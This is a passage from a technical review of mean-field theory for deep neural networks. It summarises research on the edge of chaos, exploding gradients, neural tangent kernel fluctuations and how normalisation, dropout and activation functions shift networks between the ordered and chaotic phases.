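Xiao and colleagues credit Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, with showing earlier that deep tanh networks could train even after correlations had reached their limiting value, but that these networks did not generalise. Philipp and colleagues use training error in their analysis and leave generalisation out of its scope, so their experiments are better evidence about trainability than about generalisation.

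They first measured how sensitive the loss is to a small relative change in the values of each layer. In random networks with 50 linear layers of 100 neurons, this sensitivity grew exponentially towards the input in four of seven architectures. One used SELU, an activation function designed to keep signal sizes stable. The others used tanh with batch normalisation, ReLU with batch normalisation, and tanh with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size for each input. Gradients did not explode in plain tanh networks with a weight variance of 1 and no biases, as expected at the zero-bias end of the edge.

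Philipp and colleagues then trained the four exploding architectures, each with 51 linear layers, on CIFAR-10. They chose a separate learning rate for each layer so that a bad rate wouldn't distort the comparison. To do this, they trained each layer alone for an epoch at several rates, with the others frozen, and kept the best rate. The layers nearest the input needed the smallest relative updates. They smoothed these estimates and trained every network for 500 epochs.

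The more the gradients exploded at initialisation, the higher the final training error, even when the learning rate was tuned separately for each layer. Using a single learning rate for all layers raised the error further.

This seems to contradict the perfect training accuracy in the chaotic phase. Some of the gap must come from Philipp and colleagues' use of narrow networks. Their theory suggests another reason. They define the effective depth of a trained network as, roughly, the number of layers whose changes during training act together. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the sensitivity grows by a factor r per layer, reaching an effective depth of λ takes a number of updates at least proportional to r^(λ/4). A 51-layer network can therefore learn like a much shallower one.

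An experiment supports this. The lower layers of the trained networks were replaced with linear approximations around their starting functions, which removes any joint adaptation among those layers. The tanh network with layer normalisation could be cut from a depth of 51 to 15 this way, and it still had a much lower training error than the full networks that used batch normalisation.

The two results are compatible if a network can memorise its labels without using its depth. A chaotic network needs only tiny weight changes to do this, whereas the lower bound by Philipp and colleagues applies to the larger changes needed for many layers to adapt to one another. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* similarly argues that layers near the output of a chaotic network could learn to map scattered representations to the training labels, but that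 the much larger gradients in earlier layers make it hard to optimise all layers at once. Generalisation would be highly unlikely in any case.

### The kernel is random when depth is comparable to width

The fixed-kernel theory takes the width to infinity while the depth stays finite. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, let both grow at a fixed ratio. They study fully connected ReLU networks without biases, at initialisation, for which the edge is at σ_w² = 2.

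They asked how much a diagonal entry Θ(x, x) varies from one random network to the next, and measured this by the average of Θ(x, x)² divided by the square of the average of Θ(x, x). A value of 1 means that every network has the same entry. A value of 2 means that the standard deviation is as large as the average. Their limit formulas give the following values when the input is as wide as the hidden layers:

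| Depth divided by width | Ordered | Edge | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 56 |

At the edge and in the chaotic phase, the variability grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. At a ratio of 1, the standard deviation in the chaotic phase is more than seven times the average. Since the kernel entry cannot be negative, it must be well below the average in most networks and far above it in a few. A learning rate calculated from the average kernel would be too small for most networks and too large for some.

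Seleznova and Kutyniok compared the formulas with 500 random networks for each setting, at widths of 100, 200 and 500, and found good agreement. They also found that finite networks change behaviour gradually near the edge, with the variability in the ordered phase rising as the weight variance approaches 2.

The calculation could not use the gradient independence assumption, because the assumption's small error in each layer can add up when depth and width are comparable.

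A second theorem concerns the relative change in Θ(x, x) after the first step of gradient descent on a single example. As the network grows, this change goes to zero in the ordered phase and to infinity in the chaotic phase. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica had already shown that at the edge the change grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. Seleznova and Kutyniok conclude that the fixed-kernel description can hold for deep networks only in the ordered phase.

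For the chaotic phase, this conclusion depends on the theorem's assumption that the learning rate stays constant as depth increases. At a constant rate, a very deep chaotic network would diverge anyway, so the theorem does not establish how much the kernel changes at the tiny rates that Xiao and colleagues used.

ReLU networks also differ from those with S-shaped activation functions. Seleznova and Kutyniok prove that for ReLU, in their limit, the average off-diagonal entry is at least a quarter of the average diagonal entry in every phase. In a chaotic tanh or erf network that ratio goes to zero, and the mechanism behind memorisation without generalisation depends on this. Gradients explode in both kinds of network, but a chaotic ReLU network does not turn similar inputs into unrelated ones, so its results can neither confirm nor refute the trade-off.

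### Can feature learning rescue a chaotic network?

In the fixed-kernel regime, a network's measure of similarity between images comes from its random starting weights and does not improve with training. Feature learning could in principle improve it by making the network's internal representations of images with the same label more alike.

Seleznova and Kutyniok looked for this in ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons. They trained the networks on MNIST with Adam, an optimiser that works like RMSProp but also carries over part of the previous steps, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The weight variances were 1.0 (ordered phase), 2.0 (the edge) and 2.2 (chaotic phase). At epochs 0, 100, 500 and 3,000 they computed the kernel for 100 images, ten of each digit.

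At the start, the kernel had large values on the diagonal and smaller ones elsewhere, whatever the labels. During training it developed blocks of larger values for pairs of images of the same digit, changing fastest early on. A wider gap between the same-digit and different-digit values seemed to go with better performance, and Seleznova and Kutyniok suggest that the kernel's structure could serve as an indicator of generalisation. The kernel also changed noticeably in the ordered network, although their theorem about the first step suggests otherwise.

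So real networks do learn which images belong together, which the fixed-kernel theory rules out. This makes a rescue possible in principle, but the experiment is a weak test of it, because a weight variance of 2.2 is only just past the edge of chaos and multiplies the squared gradient by about 7 over 20 layers. A direct test would use a deep tanh network well inside the chaotic phase, enough data to learn from, and a learning rate low enough to keep training stable but high enough to change the network's features. These requirements conflict, because the learning rate that keeps a very deep chaotic network stable also keeps its weights close to where they started.

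Similarly, Combette and colleagues explain that finite width makes feature learning possible but can also make the kernel badly conditioned. They add that fixed-kernel training is often competitive for fully connected networks, and that nobody has a principled explanation of why.

### One point where the trade-off disappears

In theory, a network can also avoid the trade-off without feature learning. Combette and colleagues prove that, at the zero-bias end of the edge, the kernel of an infinitely deep network is exactly proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs for two inputs, which does not collapse to a single value there.

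For tanh, the reason follows from the recursions used for the other networks. The signal size in layer k is about 1/(2k), so the weights of layer k contribute about c/(2k) to the kernel entry of two inputs with correlation c. Layer l has a stretch factor of about 1 − 1/l, so the layers above layer k multiply that contribution by about k/L. Each of the L layers therefore contributes about c/(2L), and the sum is c/2 at any large depth.

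The entries then stay finite, so the largest stable learning rate does not shrink with depth. They also remain different from one another, so the mean predictor still depends on the data. If the correlations in the ten-image example stayed at 0.8 and 0.6, the prediction would stay at 0.83, its single-layer value, at any depth.

This result holds when the width goes to infinity before the depth. In finite networks with Gaussian weights, random fluctuations of the kernel accumulate in proportion to the ratio of depth to width. Combette and colleagues find that orthogonal starting weights, which preserve signal lengths exactly up to an overall scale, remove the leading part of these fluctuations. They checked their predictions on networks of finite width and depth. The training results of Ghavasieh and colleagues are also consistent with the theorem, since their 300-layer tanh networks trained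 best close to that end of the edge. But the theorem describes a fixed kernel, so it covers how such a network would begin to learn, not how its features would change.

### Starting out biased towards one class

An untrained classifier already assigns a class to every input, because it picks the class with the largest output. In *When Bias Meets Trainability*, Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2026) studied how evenly these initial predictions are spread over the classes and how this relates to training.

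In any single random network, the average of an output over all inputs is usually not zero. Let γ be the variance of these averages across random networks, divided by the variance of an output across inputs within one network. If γ is small, an output's average hardly matters and the guesses are balanced. If γ is large, one output wins for nearly every input. For wide networks and uncorrelated random inputs, Bassi and colleagues prove that

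c = γ / (1 + γ)

where c is the correlation between two inputs in the same layer. When c is 1, γ is infinite and the untrained network puts every input into the same class. In the chaotic erf network, c* is 0.232, so γ is 0.30 and the guesses are fairly balanced.

A very deep network at the edge therefore starts out completely biased, just like an ordered one. In the ordered phase the bias persists because gradients vanish, while at the edge gradients are stable enough for training to remove it.

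To test this, Bassi and colleagues trained tanh and ReLU networks with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing whose ten classes they merged into two. They used Adam with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁷ for Fashion-MNIST. They tracked accuracy and the share of inputs that the network assigned to the class it predicted most often.

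Networks at the edge began with the strongest bias and lost it fastest. Chaotic networks learned slowest, and those with balanced guesses did not reach high accuracy. Ordered networks seemed to catch up with those at the edge after a sudden jump in accuracy. Bassi and colleagues attribute the jump partly to Adam, which can change the weights quickly even when gradients are very small. The best of these networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

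In theory, chaotic networks train fastest when each network uses its own best learning rate. These runs used one rate per data set, whatever the phase, so the slow training of the chaotic networks does not necessarily contradict the theory. Adam also takes steps of a different size from plain gradient descent, so the limit 2/λ_max does not apply to it directly. The runs show which starting point works best at a fixed, ordinary setting, but not how a chaotic network trains at a rate suited to it.

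The bias itself probably has little to do with the speed. Ordered networks are as biased as those at the edge but learn more slowly, and chaotic networks are less biased but have exploding gradients. Stable gradients would explain the results without any role for the bias, which occurs at the same place in the phase diagram. Whatever the cause of the speed, Bassi and colleagues warn that a short trial run at the edge can make a network look worse on some classes than it really is, because the initial bias has not yet gone.

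### Does training move a network towards the edge?

A network can end training in a different phase from the one it started in. In the fixed-kernel limit the phase stays the same because the weights hardly move, but in smaller networks training can change the variance a lot.

The formula for χ₁ assumes independent random weights, so it is harder to say which phase a trained network is in. *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Feng, Zhang and Lai, 2020) uses a definition that applies to any weights. Its networks were designed with a layer near the end that has as many values as the input image, so that layer's values can be fed back in repeatedly as a new input. The network is ordered if two nearly identical inputs end in the same state, and chaotic if they stay apart. The network never runs in this loop when it classifies images, so the edge of chaos defined this way is a property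 of its weights and not a direct measure of how it processes an image.

Feng and colleagues tracked the phase of a small network with two hidden layers over 20 epochs of training on Fashion-MNIST with Adam. The network started in the ordered phase and ended in the chaotic phase. Its test loss was lowest at epoch 7, when it was close to the edge between the two phases. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also moved from order to chaos and had its lowest test loss near the edge, at epoch 5. After that, both networks began to overfit, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew.

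Feng and colleagues also trained two larger networks, a ResNet, whose skip connections add the input of a group of layers to its output, and a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 these moved the other way, starting in the chaotic phase and approaching the edge as their accuracy improved. Very deep DenseNets stayed chaotic, but adding dropout and weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, brought them to the edge and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

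Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, used a network simple enough that they could calculate the edge. It had one hidden layer of 784 tanh neurons, one for each pixel in a Fashion-MNIST image, and no biases in that layer. The weight variance σ_w² started at 0.25, in the ordered phase. When they apply this layer repeatedly to its own output, the edge is at σ_w² = 1. They trained the network using SGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, and calculated the variance of the weights after each epoch.

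The variance rose linearly until it reached the edge, then more slowly. The slope was proportional to η/((1 − α)B), where η is the learning rate, α the momentum and B the batch size. The test loss was lowest when the variance was about 1.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the strength of the weight decay. A strength of 9 × 10⁻⁵ held the network at the edge for the rest of training and gave the highest test accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the timing of the lowest test loss, because they deliberately changed the network's path. It still doesn't show that the edge caused the higher accuracy, because weight decay limits overfitting by keeping weights small, and the strength that does this best could happen to leave the variance near 1.

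The timing is weaker evidence. If a network starts with small weights and trains for long enough, its weights usually grow and its test loss usually falls and then rises. The network could therefore cross the edge near the test-loss minimum by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, momentum or batch size only speeds up or slows down the whole process, including the test loss, so these changes do not separate the two trends. An experiment that moved the edge without moving the onset of overfitting would be more informative.

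These networks are also too shallow to show much about the effect of depth. With one or two hidden layers, neither vanishing gradients nor lost similarity can build up much, so a network can start far from the edge and still train well. In the 51-layer networks of Philipp and colleagues, the sensitivity of the loss to changes near the input fell while they trained only the top layers, but later returned to its original value or rose above it. They found no evidence that training all layers together moves it consistently in either direction. Training did not bring these deep networks to the edge, even after 500 epochs.

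Pre-trained models also give evidence about the state networks reach after training. Bassi and colleagues took a Vision Transformer, an image model built from attention layers, with about 300 million parameters and pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they passed in images from CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, its gradients behaved as they do at the boundary between the phases. They then trained it further on those images, with its weights either unchanged or first multiplied by 0.5 or 1.5. The unscaled model learned fastest. The model scaled by 1.5 started with less bias towards one class but never recovered, and the one scaled by 0.5 had a strong bias and small gradients.

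This fits the idea that good trained models sit near the edge, but a simpler explanation is that multiplying the weights by 0.5 or 1.5 damages what the model has learned, whichever phase it ends up in. The model also has skip connections and normalisation, which can keep gradients stable regardless of training.

Ghavasieh and colleagues, by contrast, do not generally expect trained networks to stay near a critical point, because a task has its own characteristic scales, and learning them should drive the network away. They expect the edge to provide a responsive starting point. They cite work suggesting that successive generations of deep architectures have converged towards criticality, but that would reflect which designs engineers kept rather than what gradient descent does to any one network.

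## How do normalisation and dropout move a network between the phases?

A network's phase depends on normalisation and dropout as well as on its weight and bias variances. Most modern networks use normalisation layers, and many use dropout. Normalisation that subtracts an average pushes a network towards chaos, and with Gaussian weights, batch normalisation in every layer does so whatever the initial variances. Dropout in every layer removes the boundary between the phases, which limits the depth at which a network can train. A network can therefore be far from the edge of chaos even if its designer chose the variances to put it there.

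The two main kinds of normalisation differ in what they average over. Layer normalisation takes all N values in a layer for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalisation does the same to a single neuron's values across all the examples in the current training batch. Both usually then multiply the result by a trainable gain and add a trainable shift.

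### Why ReLU networks with biases are ordered

Because ReLU outputs are never negative, two uncorrelated inputs become positively correlated in the next layer. Without biases, the correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32.

The correlation map f shows how much this shared part matters. Its power series, f(c) = a₀ + a₁c + a₂c² + …, has no negative coefficients, and they add up to 1 because f(1) = 1. The stretch factor is the slope of f at c = 1:

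χ₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ + …

This is the average power of c, weighted by the coefficients. The constant a₀ counts as power 0 and pulls the average down. It comes from the bias and the activation function's average output, which even unrelated inputs share after a layer. The powers from 2 upwards come from the nonlinearity and pull the average up. For ReLU without biases, a₀ is 0.32, a₁ is 0.5 and the rest add up to 0.18. The average is exactly 1, so the two effects cancel and the network is on the edge.

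Any bias raises a₀ and moves the network into the ordered phase. Jacot and colleagues use a setting where biases contribute a share β² of the signal, which makes χ₁ = 1 − β² for ReLU. Differences between inputs then fade over 3.5 layers at β = 0.5 and over about 100 at β = 0.1. They estimate that a common initialisation corresponds to β ≈ 1/√N, so a wide ReLU network is just inside the ordered phase.

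The kernel of an ordered ReLU network approaches its constant limit more slowly than that of a smooth network, at a rate of χ₁^(L/2) instead of about χ₁^L. This is because ReLU's kink at zero makes the slope of its correlation map differ from χ₁ by an amount proportional to √(1 − c). Jacot and colleagues suggest that the slower rate may give ReLU a good balance between training speed and generalisation.

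### Subtracting the mean after the activation

If the average output of the activation function causes the order, subtracting it should remove the order. Let φ̄ be the activation function φ minus its average E[φ(Z)], divided by its standard deviation, where Z is a standard Gaussian. Unrelated inputs now share only the bias, so a₀ = β². Without biases, all the weight is on powers of 1 or more, and the average power must exceed 1 unless φ is a straight line.

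This is a form of the Poincaré inequality, which states that for any function g with finite averages,

variance of g(Z) ≤ E[g′(Z)²]

with equality only for straight lines. Since φ̄ has variance 1, E[φ̄′(Z)²] is above 1, and χ₁ = (1 − β²) E[φ̄′(Z)²] is above 1 too when β is small enough. So any nonlinear activation function can reach the chaotic phase after this treatment. For ReLU without biases, χ₁ becomes π/(π − 1), or 1.47. It takes a bias share of β² = 1/π, nearly a third of the signal, to bring the network back to the edge.

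Jacot and colleagues prove that layer normalisation after the activation function has this effect in very wide networks. The mean over a wide layer's outputs is close to E[φ(Z)] for every input, so subtracting it amounts to shifting the activation function by a constant. Layer normalisation before the activation function has no effect in their setting, because the pre-activations across a wide layer already have mean zero and mean square 1. In a network whose signal size drifts with depth, it would still hold the size fixed.

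The ten-image example shows roughly how large the shift is. The table compares two ReLU networks without biases, one plain and one with the mean subtracted after every activation.

| Layers | κ, plain | κ, mean subtracted | Prediction, plain | Prediction, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 14 | 4.7 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Subtracting the mean improves the condition number but makes the prediction for the new image collapse at a shallower depth. For this activation function, the slope χ_c* at c* = 0 is exactly half of χ₁, so in a deep network each additional layer roughly halves the prediction. The squared gradient also grows about 2,000-fold over 20 layers, so the learning rate has to be reduced to match.

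Jacot and colleagues recommend only a slight move towards chaos, because even on the edge the ReLU kernel has a large constant part, which slows training. In a six-layer network, every entry of the normalised kernel was above 0.2. Layer normalisation without biases moves the network much further, but adjusting β controls how far. At β = 0.5, χ₁ is 1.10.

Jacot and colleagues tried subtracting ReLU's mean in the generator of a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Such generators often collapse to producing a single image, which they link to the constant part of the kernel. With the mean subtracted, their generator produced good images of faces without batch normalisation. The evidence is a set of sample images, and they also changed the scaling of the weights and the learning rate of each layer, partly to remove artefacts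 typical of convolutional generators. So it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the normalisation.

### Rescaling is not enough

Some forms of normalisation only rescale. Xiao and colleagues analysed one such form in an idealised ReLU network with skip connections, where each layer adds a small random change to its input. The signal and the kernel's entries grow exponentially with depth t. The diagonal entries are teᵗ, which is about ten billion at t = 20.

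Dividing the signal by a constant after each step stops this growth. The diagonal entries become t and the off-diagonal ones about t/4. Their ratio is the same as before, so the condition number still converges to m/3 + 1 for m training images, as it does for a plain ReLU network at the edge of chaos. This limit is 4.3 for ten images and 334 for a thousand.

The rescaling means the learning rate no longer has to shrink exponentially, but it doesn't change the network's phase. It multiplies the whole kernel by the same factor, so the constant part remains. Xiao and colleagues call this rescaling "layer norm", but it omits the subtraction that gives layer normalisation its chaotic effect.

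### Batch normalisation once, and in every layer

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean over examples instead of neurons. Jacot and colleagues first consider a single batch normalisation layer after the last activation function, with the whole training set as the batch. In an ordered network, the pattern in which all outputs move together limits the learning rate. Subtracting each neuron's batch average stops changes to the earlier weights from producing this pattern. Only the output layer's bias can still produce it, through a term of size β². The result covers only this pattern, so it does not establish how fast the network would learn the others.

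*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* analyses fully connected networks with Gaussian weights and batch normalisation before every activation function. In these networks, the variances of the initial weights and biases, σ_w² and σ_b², no longer matter, so tuning them cannot bring the network to the edge of chaos. Doubling a layer's weights doubles both each neuron's values and their standard deviation across the batch, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. The bias is the same for every example in the batch, so subtracting the mean removes it.

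As a second consequence, gradients explode exponentially with depth, whatever the activation function. The proof assumes that the batch settles into a state in which every pair of examples is equally correlated. Simulations with common functions such as ReLU and tanh always reached such a state. Functions that grow quickly, such as high powers of ReLU, can instead let a few examples dominate the batch.

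For ReLU and a large batch, the gradient explosion has the same source as the chaos after layer normalisation. Different examples in the batch end up sharing a fraction 1/π of their signal. Batch normalisation subtracts this shared part and scales the remaining 68% back up to full size, which magnifies small differences and the squared gradient by 1/0.68 = 1.47 per layer. This factor is the value of χ₁ for ReLU with its mean subtracted.

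Gradients explode faster with smaller batches. For ReLU networks, the formula gives a growth factor for the squared gradient of 1.52 per layer with a batch of 32, 1.70 with a batch of 10 and 3.08 with a batch of 4. Even in the large-batch limit, where the factor is about 1.47, the squared gradient grows about 200 million-fold over 50 layers. Linear networks have the slowest growth, with a factor of (B − 2)/(B − 3) per layer for a batch of B examples, which approaches 1 as the batch grows.

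Even a linear network can have exploding gradients with batch normalisation, which shows that the batch itself is a source of chaos. One experiment passed two batches of 64 points, identical except for one point, through a network whose only nonlinearity was batch normalisation. The batches became less similar with depth, because the changed point alters the mean and standard deviation used to rescale all the others. The theory confirms that the correlation between batches decays exponentially with depth for any activation function, so the network loses information about which inputs were close to each other, as in the chaotic phase.

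### A limit of about 50 layers

The experiments in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* used ReLU networks of width 384 on MNIST. Networks deeper than about 50 layers did not reach good accuracy at any batch size. This depth limit was nearly the same with RMSProp, on CIFAR-10 and with batch statistics computed over smaller groups of examples. The limit followed a curve at 16 times the depth over which the squared gradient grows by a factor of e. For large batches, the curve is at about 42 layers. Like the factor of six in plain networks, the 16 comes from experiment.

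These maps show test accuracy, not training accuracy, so a network that memorised its training images but failed on new ones would look the same as one that never trained. For chaotic networks, the main question is which of these happens. The gradient measurements are better evidence that training itself breaks down.

Those measurements also explain why batch-normalised networks of 10 to 50 layers can train despite their exploding gradients. The enormous gradients near the input make the weights there enormous after the first step of gradient descent. With batch normalisation, the size of the weights does not affect the output, so larger weights only make later gradients smaller. After that first step, gradients are of similar size across the layers of a moderately deep network. A plain chaotic network has no such correction and needs a tiny learning rate.

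In deeper networks the correction overshoots, and the weights of the lowest layers become so large that later updates hardly change them. In VGG19, a 19-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-100, the gradients relative to the weights also became about equal across layers after about ten epochs.

Making the activation function more linear raises the limit on trainable depth. For tanh this means a smaller gain, which keeps values near the centre of the curve. For ReLU it means a positive shift, which keeps most values on the side where ReLU passes them unchanged. Both changes increased the trainable depth as predicted. A third method is to raise the small constant, usually about 10⁻⁵, that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. When this constant was near 1, gradients stopped exploding and very deep networks trained. Batch normalisation then no longer scales signals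 all the way up to unit variance.

### Batch normalisation without exploding gradients

The proof of exploding gradients assumes Gaussian weights. Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, replaced them with random orthogonal matrices, which rotate a signal without stretching it. They also used a linear activation function, set the batch size equal to the width, and omitted mean subtraction from batch normalisation.

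In this network, only batch normalisation can stretch a gradient, and only while the representations of the examples in a batch are not yet orthogonal to each other. Meterez and colleagues prove that the representations' distance from orthogonality shrinks exponentially with depth. The stretching added by each layer shrinks too, so the total stays finite however many layers there are. The paper's bound on the average logarithm of the gradient does not depend on depth, and it holds at finite width.

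The bound grows as the fifth power of the width, so at width 100 it is far too loose to estimate the size of the gradients. In simulations, though, the gradients stayed flat with depth, while those of networks with Gaussian weights grew exponentially. The result requires the examples in a batch to be linearly independent, and the gradients exploded again when Meterez and colleagues repeated images within a batch. However, they found that random batches from standard image datasets are almost always linearly independent.

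Real networks need nonlinear activation functions, which push the representations away from orthogonality in every layer. Meterez and colleagues therefore multiply the input to tanh or sine by a factor that decreases with depth, so that the growth rates of the gradients add up to a finite total. With this scheme and standard batch normalisation, networks of width 100 reached similar training accuracy on CIFAR-10 at very different depths. They performed much better than a linear version, so the scaling had not made them effectively linear. In a tanh network with 1,000 layers, the weights of the middle layers stayed nearly orthogonal during training, although their gradients were not negligible.

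So batch normalisation does not have to cause exploding gradients. The comparison across depths reports training accuracy, so it does not show whether these networks also generalise at great depth. Meterez and colleagues aim for orthogonality, but if all the examples in a batch are orthogonal, every pair is equally dissimilar, as in an extremely chaotic network. The last layer then has no similarities to use on new images, so any generalisation at great depth would have to come from features that the network learns during training.

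### Dropout in every layer

Dropout keeps each neuron's output with probability ρ, the keep probability, and divides the outputs it keeps by ρ so that the average signal stays the same. It is meant to stop a network from relying too much on particular neurons. Each training example gets its own random mask, the set of neurons that stay on.

Schoenholz and colleagues added this to the mean-field equations. For a single input, dropout acts like an increase in the weight variance from σ_w² to σ_w²/ρ. For two inputs with independent masks, the average product of their pre-activations does not change. So the size of each signal goes up and the part they share does not. If two inputs are identical in one layer, their correlation in the next is no longer 1 but 1 − h, where

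h = (1 − ρ) σ_w² E[φ(√q* Z)²] / (ρ q*)

and q* is the signal size with dropout.

Since h is positive for any ρ below 1, c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. Even the same image, sent through twice, comes out different. This removes the sharp boundary between order and chaos, and the depth scale of the correlation, ξ_c, stays finite for every choice of variances. In the erf network on the edge, a keep probability of 0.99 lowers c* from 1 to 0.85 and ξ_c from infinity to 9.6 layers. (If two inputs shared a mask, identical inputs would stay identical.)

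Schoenholz and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiments with keep probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94. Switching off 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ_c predicted the trainable region well at all three settings. Dropout hardly affects the size of gradients near the old edge, so the limit must have come from the loss of similarity rather than from vanishing or exploding gradients. This makes the dropout runs the best evidence that ξ_c controls trainable depth.

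### How quickly does dropout shorten the depth scale?

Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, worked out where the correlation settles. Let m be 1 − c*, and let g be the second derivative of the correlation map at c = 1. Expanding the map near c = 1 gives, for a smooth activation function,

h = (g/2) m² − (χ₁ − 1) m

On the edge, the last term vanishes and m = √(2h/g). For the erf network, g = 0.8 and h = 0.0082, which gives m = 0.143, close to the 0.147 of the full map. The slope at the new fixed point is about 1 − √(2gh), so ξ_c shrinks in proportion to 1/√h as dropout increases.

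ReLU follows a different law because of its kink. When two nearly identical signals fall on opposite sides of zero, ReLU passes one and blocks the other. The share of neurons where this happens is proportional to √m, and the squared difference at each is proportional to m, so their total effect is proportional to m^(3/2) instead of m². As a result, ξ_c shrinks only as h^(−1/3). With 1% dropout, ξ_c is about 6 layers in a ReLU network without biases, against 9.6 in the erf network. Reducing dropout to 0.01% helps the ReLU network less, raising its ξ_c to about 31 layers, against about 87 in the erf network.

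Because of the square root, weak dropout in several layers shortens the depth scale more than strong dropout in a few, even if the average is the same. Fernandez Sarmiento therefore proposes concentrating dropout in a few layers. For smooth activation functions, putting twice the dropout in half of the layers should increase the effective depth scale by a factor of about √2. The theory does not determine where these layers should be. A separate argument for placing them near the input is that the noise from each mask then reaches more of the later layers.

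To test this, Fernandez Sarmiento moved a block of three layers with 20% dropout through a six-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10. As the block moved from the input to the output, the final test loss rose steadily from 1.82 to 3.62 and accuracy fell from 43.1% to 39.5%. In fully connected networks, putting dropout in the early layers lowered the final test loss by 18–35% and raised accuracy by 0.6–1.6 percentage points, compared with spreading the same average dropout evenly.

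Most of that gain came late in training. At each network's lowest test loss, the difference was only 1.4–2.5%, so early dropout mainly slowed overfitting. The CIFAR comparisons also chose the dropout profiles by test loss, which inflates the gains. On a speech dataset with separate validation data, a fully connected network still had 12.6% lower test loss. On financial data, early dropout cut the final loss by 68% but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

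It is unclear whether the longer depth scale caused any of these gains. The block experiment varied only the position of the dropout, and position does not matter in the theory of depth scales. The experiment therefore supports the argument about reaching later layers but not the calculation near the edge of chaos.

Training can also lower the correlation between different images. In a 12-layer ReLU network with 0.1% dropout, the average last-layer correlation between different CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.90 to 0.76 over 35 epochs. The theory of random networks predicts that the correlation would rise to 0.98 in a much deeper network.

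### A single dropout layer before the output

If dropout is used only once, just before the output layer, it cannot limit ξ_c, because no later layers can build on the noise. Xiao and colleagues calculated its effect on the neural tangent kernel. The entries for pairs of different inputs stay the same, and only the diagonal entries grow. In the ordered phase the condition number then converges to

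κ = 1 + m p* / ((1/ρ − 1)(p* − σ_b²))

instead of growing exponentially, where p* is the value that all the kernel's entries approach without dropout. For the ordered erf network and ten images, this is about 1,150 with a keep probability of 0.99 and 48 with 0.8. Without dropout, κ was 4.2 million at 40 layers. Xiao and colleagues confirmed the formula by computing κ for several keep probabilities.

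The larger diagonal that appears to avoid slow training also shrinks a deep ordered network's predictions. A keep probability of 0.99 adds 0.027 to the diagonal. In the ten-image example, this lowers the average prediction for the new image from 0.77 to about 0.40 at 20 layers, and from 0.78 to about 0.0009 at 40 layers.

The formula also gives each image one fixed mask. A network can then fit the labels partly by recognising masks, which does not help with new images. In practice dropout draws a new mask at every step, which removes this shortcut. So the lower κ probably overstates how much easier such a network is to train.

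The table brings together the effects of each intervention. Where a cell about generalisation refers to predictions, it relies on the fixed-kernel theory.

| Intervention | Direction of shift | Effect on training | Effect on generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation after the activation | Towards chaos; χ₁ rises from 1 to 1.47 for ReLU without biases | Lower κ, but the learning rate must shrink exponentially with depth | Predictions fade faster with depth |
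| Layer normalisation before the activation | None in very wide networks with a constant signal size | None | None |
| Rescaling without subtracting the mean (ReLU with skip connections) | None | Stops the kernel growing exponentially; κ still tends to m/3 + 1 | Little change |
| One batch normalisation layer after the last activation | Away from order | Removes the pattern that caps the learning rate | Not established |
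| Batch normalisation in every layer, Gaussian weights | Chaos, whatever the initial variances | Gradients explode; limit of about 50 layers for ReLU | Similarity between batches fades with depth |
| Batch normalisation in every layer, orthogonal weights and nearly linear activations | Representations become nearly orthogonal | Gradients stay stable; training accuracy hardly depends on depth | Doubtful at great depth, but little tested |
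| Dropout in every layer | Removes the boundary; c* falls below 1 | Limit of about 100 layers at ρ = 0.99 | Reduces overfitting in shallow networks, especially when placed early |
| One dropout layer before the output | Stays ordered, but the kernel's diagonal grows | κ stays finite at any depth | Predictions shrink towards zero in deep ordered networks |

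## How do activation functions and skip connections change the phases?

The activation function determines whether a network has a curve of critical settings or only one, and how quickly different inputs become alike at those settings. Skip connections slow the rate at which inputs become alike but don't stop it. Designers can adjust the activation function to suit a network's depth. With this adjustment, 50-layer networks without skip connections or normalisation came within two percentage points of a standard ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet, but they needed a stronger optimiser than SGD.

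### Why ReLU has a single critical point

The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and a Gaussian pre-activation is positive half the time whatever its variance. The stretch factor χ₁ is therefore σ_w²/2, which equals 1 only at σ_w² = 2. At this value, each layer preserves the signal's variance and adds σ_b² to it, so any bias variance makes the signal grow without limit. The only setting with χ₁ = 1 and a bounded signal is therefore σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0. Kaiming He and colleagues recommended this setting, now called He initialisation, in 2015 because it keeps the signal size constant.

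Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope α instead of setting them to zero. Its critical point is at σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²), again without biases. Hayou and colleagues call this kind of edge "weak" because each signal keeps its original size instead of settling at a common q*.

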